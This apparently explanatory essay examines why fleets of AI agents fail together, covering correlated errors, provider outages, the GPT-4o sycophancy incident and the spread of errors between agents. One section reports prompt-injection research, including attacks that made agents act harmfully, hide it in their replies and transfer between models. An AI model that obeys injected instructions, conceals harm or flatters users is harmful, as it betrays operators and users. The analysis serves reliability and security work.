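Without a checker, agents that run on small models look much worse. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on difficult multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter model got 64.3% right in a single attempt. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 53% in every arrangement they tried, including votes and debates that used more computing power than the larger model's single attempt.

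A strong model at the end of the process couldn't make up for weak ones at the start. Accuracy was 52.9% when the large model combined answers proposed by the small one, and 69.6% when the small model combined the large one's answers. These are older models that don't reason at length, and Wunderlich and colleagues compressed them to save memory, which may have hurt the small one more. They also tested only 1,000 questions.

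Comparisons between a team and a single agent can mislead if the team gets more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. A team of communicating agents had beaten a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also make several attempts. The teams were about four points less accurate on average than a single agent with several attempts or an equal budget.

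In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, unless it had trouble using the text it was given. Wunderlich and colleagues found that teams had a small advantage of one to three points over a vote at equal cost. The much larger gains in Wang and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to the scorer, which let agents see which of their teammates' ideas had worked before building on them.

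*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a condition for when many short attempts beat one long one at equal cost. Suppose a short attempt fails 20% of the time (p = 0.2) and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1). The fleet will then fail on at least βp, or 2%, of tasks, however many attempts the operator runs. If a single agent fails on 5% of tasks no matter how long it thinks, a large enough fleet will do better. But if half the failures are shared, the fleet will fail on at least 10% of tasks, and the single agent is the better choice.

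## Do AI agents make their mistakes independently?

Even if two copies of a model fail independently on any given task, across a set of tasks they can fail together far more often than the product of their overall failure rates, because the tasks that are hard for one copy are hard for all of them. Different models also share many of their failures, though usually fewer than copies of one model do.

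### Tasks that are hard for every copy

Engineers first met this problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the versions generally won't, even if the teams never communicate.

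Eckhardt and Lee defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. For AI agents, the difficulty θ of a task is the chance that a copy of the model fails on it. The loss probability p is the average of θ over all tasks.

They illustrated the effect with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Both actually land tails in 26% of tosses, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², even though neither coin affects the other.

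In the same way, the chance that n copies of a model all fail is the average of θⁿ over all the tasks, which can be much larger than pⁿ. Here are four models that each fail 10% of the time:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Three copies all fail | Ten copies all fail | A majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance of failure | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 2.8% |
| Half have a 20% chance, the rest none | 0.4% | 1 in 20 million | 5.2% |
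| One in five has a 50% chance, the rest none | 2.5% | 1 in 5,000 | 10% |
| One in ten always defeats the model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An operator who gives each task to only one copy can't tell the four models apart, even though extra copies help a great deal under the model in the first row and not at all under the one in the last.

For two copies, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ. Failures are independent only if every task is equally hard, because only then is the variance zero. The same variance term appears for probes when nobody knows how dusty their route is, but a single unknown p applies to the whole probe mission, whereas θ varies by task.

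A low failure rate doesn't make independence safer to assume. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000, where most inputs are trivial and 10% of the programs fail on the hardest. A vote among five versions would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

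Copies of the same language model fit this description closely. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 models to make rough estimates and measured each error in powers of ten. Each model answered each of 529 questions about 350 times. On any given question, two copies' deviations from their model's average were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But that average was often far from the truth. For a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from differences between questions, and only 9% came from differences between answers to the same question.

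Averaging can reduce only the random part of the error, so the average of thirty copies' answers typically had an error 1.7% smaller than one copy's. If the copies had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut the error by 74% to 79%. The effective number of independent agents in a team of 30 was 1.1.

Discussion made the copies look more reliable than they were. After two rounds of reading one another's answers, teams of five disagreed 93% less, but the error they shared hardly changed. The models were fairly small and had their thinking modes off, so the percentages may not hold for stronger ones.

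### One program, written 27 times and then 48 times

The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, based on 15 conditions that are mostly about geometry. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more.

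Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their separate failure rates if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones turned up at both universities. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, though the first program failed every time the second did.

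Programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students' programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused at least 71 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of the four fail.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

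That ratio of 3.7 is much lower than the students' ratio of ten, but it understates how closely some of the programs' failures matched. One poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, so its chance overlap with the others' failures accounts for about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio was far higher, from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal.

The results also imply that 16 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs with identical failures. Only 21 programs failed at all, so there can be 121 such pairs only if 16 programs share one set of failures and two others share another. If the programs failed independently, probably no input in the million would have made even three of them fail together.

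Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit inside a circle of radius 5 centered on (5, 0), but the only circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program that uses the second circle would wrongly calculate that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 10. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle, so the faulty method often gives the right result and can pass 200 tests. The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding agents, although no program written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

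Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting the one poor program. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173.

The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. Most of the perfect trios (10,296 out of 11,844) contained at least two programs that never failed, so the third could not change the result. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs. This happened in all 4,400 trios with at least two of the 16 matching programs, because two are enough to win the vote. Voting therefore reduced the risk of getting the circle fault from one in three to about one in four.

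The experiment covers one specification, with only one program from each combination of agent, model and language. Its results point to a conclusion similar to Knight and Leveson's, that voting among versions can be worthwhile but may be much less reliable than a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently would suggest.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

Different models tend to struggle with the same tasks. In an experiment described in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models had to judge their teammates in the card game Hanabi, and some teammates were harder to judge than others. That difference and each model's accuracy were enough to predict that models would make errors together 4 to 11 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Mixing different models did not remove this effect.

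For a vote, it also matters whether the models that fail give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. They took every pair of models, looked only at the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

| Set of results | Models | Wrong answers that match | Expected from random choice |
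|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models almost always agreed when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Even after accounting for these similarities, more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often.

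Part of the reason may be that strong models probably miss mostly questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, where other strong models are likely to choose the same option. A weak model misses many ordinary questions too and may be close to guessing, so two weak models often choose differently. Models also learn from similar text, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that different models represent language in similar ways. Their data can't separate these explanations.

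Strong models also share errors when they judge other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when leading models from different companies chose the better of two answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42. Six such judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a checker overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

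In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A vote of all 15 got 84.3%, better than 11 of the models but worse than the other four. If the 15 had failed independently with the same individual scores, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

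The models also tended to be right on the same questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions, when we would expect about three if their answers were independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This may be too generous, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

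Errors in AI forecasts also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three agents judged how prediction markets should be settled. Having the agents vote improved accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. When one agent failed, the others often failed for the same reason, usually because the evidence they had found was unclear, incomplete or misleading.

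The results for code are more mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs in five languages for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a vote of five did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independence would have given. Changing the language or the style of the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

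Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less correlated failures, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong option the models picked, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a faulty program failed, after allowing for how many it failed. In code, weaker models shared simple mistakes that stronger ones avoided. On one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow, and four models wrote 209 of them. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the very largest models, so their study can't show whether those models' failures are more alike or less.

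### Ways to measure shared failure

No single number fully describes how much the failures of a group of agents depend on each other. The most common measure is the correlation between pairs of agents, but its highest possible value depends on how often each agent fails. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of tasks and a better one fails on 1%, all of which the first agent also fails. The weaker agent then never succeeds where the better one fails, yet the correlation is only 0.3 because their failure rates differ so much.

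Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, warn that this effect can even reverse a comparison, making the more dependent of two pairs of agents look less dependent. In their main experiment, on 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to a second. When both agents were copies of a small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, and the correlation was 0.92. Replacing one copy with a different model lowered the dependence, but choosing that model from another company did not clearly lower it further.

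Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group fails together, so Chen (2026) measured this directly for 67 language models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% that two standard statistical models predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 problems is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. On programming tasks, all the models tested failed on the same 7.9%.

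When every model gets a question wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can get it right, whether it uses a vote or a perfect checker. How often this happens depends on the question format. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them, a higher share than with multiple choice.

Each of these measures leaves something out:

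| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures compared with chance | 429 inputs instead of 115 (Ron and colleagues) | How many programs failed on each input |
| Matching answers when both are wrong | 60% instead of 33% (Kim and colleagues) | How often both are wrong |
| Correlation between pairs | 0.92 (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | How often larger groups fail together |
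| Rate at which every model fails | 5.2% (Chen) | Whether anyone can identify the right answer on other tasks |
| Share of the independent gain that a vote achieves | 44% (Nogueira and colleagues) | How good the individual programs are |

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines two of these by counting how often both models give the same wrong answer. That count is more useful for a vote, while an operator with a good checker needs to know how often all the agents fail at once.

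None of the measures shows why agents fail together, and different failures can have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most came from the same misconception. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

### From benchmarks to working agents

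A correlation measured on a benchmark depends on the tasks as much as on the model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing each task in a benchmark. Failures among its copies are then uncorrelated. Adding an equal number of impossible tasks raises the correlation to 0.33, although the model is the same. Nogueira and colleagues excluded 824 problems as too difficult and 342 as too easy, which makes sense for studying faults but leaves a different mix of tasks from ordinary work. An operator therefore can't use a benchmark correlation to calculate the effective number of agents in a working fleet.

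Task difficulty makes agents' failures correlated only when they attempt the same task or similar ones. If a thousand agents each take a task at random from a large and varied supply, the difficulty of one agent's task is unrelated to that of another's. If the probability of failure is known to be 0.1, about 100 of them would fail, give or take about 20. But if the thousand tasks are parts of one job and all need a skill that the model lacks, nearly all the agents could fail.

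*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models that work with images and text on the same 157 simulated robot-control tasks, with one attempt per task. The best model, Astra, completed 126. Together the ten completed 142, but only eight tasks were completed by all ten. The 15 tasks that no model completed included all eight sitting tasks in the set. Every model would have failed at a job made up of sitting tasks, despite Astra's overall success rate of 80%.

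The other nine models completed 16 tasks that Astra did not, which suggests that the models' abilities are partly complementary. But each model had only one attempt per task, so Astra might have completed some of those 16 on a second try. *LiveUIBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern for agents that operate apps. Weaker models completed some tasks that stronger ones failed, but no model completed most of the tasks.

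Benchmarks can also make shared failure look worse than it would be in practice. Of the five legal questions that all 15 models missed, one depended on a government resolution that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed doctrine. A working agent could look up the resolution or ask what the question meant. Tools can also help with other tasks if agents use them to find information or test their work.

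However, most of these experiments ran the models separately, under controlled conditions. Working agents may also share instructions and tools and repeat one another's mistakes, which can make them fail together even on easy tasks. The benchmarks don't measure this, so a low correlation between errors in a test doesn't guarantee a low one in use.

An operator can get better evidence by giving several copies the same sample of real tasks and counting how often all of them fail. The sample has to be large if the acceptable risk is small. Even if every task in a random sample of 300 is solved by at least one copy, the true rate at which all of them fail could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

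## What can make a whole fleet of agents fail at once?

A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks leaves out rare events that make every copy fail. An agent may complete 99 tasks in 100 all year, then fail along with the rest of its fleet when the company that runs its model has a network outage. In the beta-factor model, such an outage is part of the shared term βp, which extra units can't reduce.

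Four kinds of event can stop or mislead many agents together:

| Event | Units it reaches | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty version of the model | Every agent running that version | The provider restores an older version or fixes the new one |
| An outage of a shared provider or tool | Every agent that depends on it, even if the agents run different models | The service recovers |
| A hostile input | Agents that read it and act on it | Someone removes or blocks it, or replaces the model with a more resistant one |
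| An error or instruction that agents pass on | Agents that read what an affected agent wrote | Someone finds and clears every copy of it |

### A fault in every copy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

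The update combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version passed its automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and although some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI launched it based on the users' reactions. A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. Every copy had the fault, so a few copies were enough to reveal it, but the trial measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people.

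The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

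Ordinary software had a more disruptive failure in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The update crashed millions of computers. Television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. The Hacker News (2024) describes the main cause as a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the software handled.

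The fault arrived in an update file of instructions for spotting new threats, and customers' choice of program version didn't control such files. Many customers had reason to think they were protected, because CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages and let them stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike later decided to release the instruction files gradually too, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported.

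Agents can have the same weakness. An operator might keep half of a fleet on last month's model as a precaution, but if both halves load the same tool or instruction file, a bad change to it reaches every agent.

### A provider that stops answering

An outage cuts off access to a model without making the model itself worse. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers restarted a network program, and many servers lost their connections. Full recovery took more than 15 hours. At the peak, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did about 25% of requests through the API, the interface that other programs use to reach the models.

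The servers were redundant, but they shared a daily update schedule. That shared schedule was the coupling factor, as it is in a nuclear plant that services all its pumps on the same day. OpenAI has since turned off the automatic updates.

A 25% error rate can stop nearly every agent in a fleet, because an agent can make hundreds of requests during one task. If each of 100 requests has an independent 25% chance of failing and the agent stops at the first error, its chance of finishing is about 1 in 3 trillion. If it can try each request up to six times, the chance is about 98%. Retries are less effective in practice, because a disconnected server may stay disconnected for hours. Thousands of agents retrying at once also put extra load on the servers that still work, which can make those servers fail too.

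An outage does less damage than a faulty version if the agents have saved their work and can resume later. A job with no deadline may lose only a day. If the agents have to respond to events as they happen, the operator loses the whole fleet for as long as the outage lasts.

Using two providers helps only if they don't depend on the same third company. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network delivers about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the downtime at about five and a half hours. An operator who had split a fleet between OpenAI and Anthropic could have had trouble with both halves.

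A more puzzling case came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail together. Anthropic's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lasted until 16:16 and that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. OpenAI's first problem, a routing error, ran from about 14:43 to 15:17, so all three services were in trouble at once for at least half an hour.

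SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", but by the next day nobody had confirmed a common cause. Coincidence would be surprising, because if three services were each disrupted 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be disrupted together for only about 30 seconds a year. But this calculation can't rule out coincidence, because outages may cluster in busy hours even when nothing else connects them.

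### An input chosen to cause failure

Nobody chooses the tasks in benchmarks or ordinary use to make an agent fail. An attacker can try thousands of inputs in private, keep one that makes the agent fail, and put it where many agents will read it. The average failure rate over all inputs then matters much less than the failure rate on the worst input the attacker can find. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker can pick a task whose difficulty θ is close to 1.

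A common attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will follow them instead of its operator's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final reply.

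The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers can succeed even if most of their attempts fail. Contestants beat Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and Gemini in all 37.

The gap widens when an attacker reuses an attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that, for the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. An operator who runs 1,000 copies of Opus and takes 0.5% as the loss probability p would expect a hostile web page to hijack about five of them. But if the page carries an attack that has already worked on Opus, it might hijack 500 or more, because the randomness in the model's output spares only some of the copies.

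Mixing models gives uneven protection, because attacks carry over much better in one direction than in the other:

| Attacks that had beaten | Tried on | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least resistant | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |

If half of a fleet runs Opus and half runs a weaker model, an attack developed on the weaker model will probably fail on the Opus half, but one that works on Opus will probably hijack many agents in both halves. An operator who adds a weaker model for variety also gives attackers an easier target.

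Attacks also transferred between models in other tests. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that had worked on GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that successful attacks transferred widely. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacks transferred strongly to newer models, including one from the GPT-6 family.

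The competition probably overstates the danger of any single attempt. Contestants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't do, and most of the models had their reasoning turned off. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated how often attacks transferred between models. The Opus figures come from only 44 attacks. But even if all the rates were several times lower, an attack that had already worked on a model would be far more dangerous to its copies than the average attempt.

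### Mistakes that travel

A hostile instruction on a web page reaches only the agents that read the page, unless one of them passes it on. Honest mistakes can spread the same way, as when one agent wrongly writes in a shared file that a test is broken and the others stop running it.

Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a reproduction number, R, the average number of others to whom each case passes a disease. For agents, R is roughly m × t, where m is the number of agents that read what an affected agent writes and t is the chance that a reader accepts the error and repeats it. If R is below 1, a single error reaches an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents, including the one that made it, and then dies out. If R is above 1, the error may still die out early by luck, but otherwise it reaches a large share of the fleet. With readers chosen at random, that share s satisfies

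s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

| Readers per agent (m) | Chance each accepts and repeats it (t) | R | Agents reached in a large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2 on average |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 10 on average |
| 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 58% of the fleet, if it takes hold |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 94% of the fleet, if it takes hold |

Raising t from 9% to 15% increases the damage in a fleet of 10,000 from about ten agents to about 5,800. An operator who tests agents in pairs might not notice the difference between those two rates.

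Fleets whose agents exchange many messages can easily pass the threshold. The agents that worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof sent an average of 270 messages each. Suppose each message had one reader and an agent repeated a mistaken idea in all its messages. The idea could spread if each reader had more than a 0.4% chance of accepting and repeating it. A shared database can be worse, because one bad note may reach every agent without anyone repeating it.

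Malicious instructions can spread too. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 work on attacks that propagate themselves through networks of agents. Their results also roughly indicate t for copies of a model. If a tested attack works at least half the time and each hijacked agent passes it to three others, R is at least 1.5. R could be much lower, because this assumes that hijacked agents always pass the attack on, which the competition didn't test.

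The harm a spreading error does depends on how the result is checked. Lean checked the result for Anthropic's thousand agents, so bad advice in their shared notes could only waste their time. If a vote decides the result, the error may win. An operator can't rely on disagreement as a warning either, because discussion can remove the disagreement and leave the shared error in place, as it did for the copies in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study.

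### Monoculture and repair

These events all do more damage when more agents share a model, provider or notes. Critics call this problem algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define it as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They accept that a shock can make all those decisions go wrong together, but their main result is that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

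Their case is hiring. Two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Of three applicants, only one is good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks that person first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. A shared algorithm is a little more accurate, at 53%, 29% and 18%. A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

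| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 41.3% | 40.3% |
| The algorithm | 43.4% | 41.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, but they end up slightly worse off than if neither had (41.0% instead of 41.3%). When the shared ranking puts the good applicant last, both firms miss that applicant, whereas two recruiters often make different mistakes. Agents that use the same ranked list to choose which approach to try next have a similar problem.

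*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. It divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it to each task. Systems built on one model therefore vary in how much they fail together, although the experiments used models much simpler than today's agents.

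The main reply is that people can repair software everywhere at once. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) points out that programmers can patch Microsoft's software, whereas a farmer can do nothing for a blighted potato crop. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that one system maintained by experts is far more secure than two maintained by people with less skill. It adds that two systems provide little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato in South America.

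Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 argument, has since partly defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove, because the outcomes come directly from one ranking. They also argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't raise unemployment, since the number of jobs stays the same. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring.

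The point about jobs doesn't apply to a fleet of agents, because a thousand agents could all fail at their tasks. In hiring, somebody fills each job, and if one firm rejects an applicant, another may still hire that person.

Hedden and Raghavan also found an advantage for variety that does apply to agents. In their simulation, each person chose whichever of two options had done better so far. When everyone saw all the earlier results, a run of bad luck could make the whole group abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that didn't share results were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify it. Agents that read all of one another's notes could abandon a good approach in the same way.

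Running a whole fleet on one model doesn't necessarily increase the average loss. Suppose each model develops one serious fault a year that takes a day to fix. A fleet of 1,000 agents on one model loses all 1,000 for one day a year. If the operator divides the fleet equally among ten models with faults on different days, it loses 100 agents on each of ten days. The total loss is the same, but there are ten faults to find and fix instead of one. The mixed fleet is still the better choice for an operator who needs at least 900 agents working every day.

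The GPT-4o update supports the case for repair, since OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone in about a day. Recovery took longer for CrowdStrike's customers, because many crashed computers couldn't download a correction and had to be repaired by hand. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Most fleets of agents are closer to the GPT-4o case, because the provider runs the model on its own servers and can replace it there.

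Vulnerability to hostile inputs is harder to fix, though a new model can help a great deal. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% worked, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But during the competition, successes against each model kept rising almost in proportion to attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks, and blocking the known ones would have left others to find.

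Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended a compromise for ordinary software. Everyone runs the same program, but an automatic process makes each copy slightly different, so it is harder for one attack to work on all of them. Copies of a language model already vary randomly in the words they generate, but that is not enough to stop an attack that works half the time. An operator would have to vary something that changes whether the attack works at all.

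## What if a single failed agent can do harm?

If a failed agent can delete somebody's files or break into a stranger's computer, the fleet is like the freight train with its tanks of chlorine, where no unit may fail. Suppose ten agents attempt one problem and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer. Each agent succeeds half the time and has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of doing serious damage. The fleet solves the problem 99.9% of the time, with a 1% chance of damage. Sending 100 agents instead increases the chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points, but raises the chance of damage to 9.5%.

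### The chance of at least one harmful failure

Let p now stand for the chance of a harmful failure on one task. If failures are independent, the chance that N tasks produce at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million tasks, and is almost certain to happen in ten million. When the chance of a harmful failure per task, p, is small, the chance of at least one in N tasks depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of harmful failures. An average of 0.01 gives a 1% chance of at least one, and an average of 3 gives a 95% chance.

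N is the number of tasks, not agents. An operator who divides a fixed set of tasks among 1,000 agents instead of ten finishes sooner and runs about the same risk. The risk grows when the fleet does more work, either because many agents try the same problem or because agents are cheap enough to justify work that nobody would have done before.

To keep the chance of any harm in a million tasks below 1%, p has to be below about one in 100 million. Ordinary testing can't establish that, because it would take about 300 million tests without a harmful failure to show it with 95% confidence.

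### When harmful failures come together

If 1,000 agents each have a probability p = 0.001 of failing harmfully, the average number of harmful failures is one, whether or not the agents fail independently. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful failure, but only about a 1-in-9-million chance of ten or more. If every failure comes from a single shared cause, there is a 99.9% chance that no agent does harm and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do.

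Which of these is worse depends on how the harm grows with k, the number of agents that fail. If one failure does 1 unit of harm, the averages are:

| How harm grows | Example | Average harm if failures are independent | Average harm with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first failure does all of it | Agents leak the same password | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| In proportion to k | Each agent sends one wrong refund | 1 | 1 |
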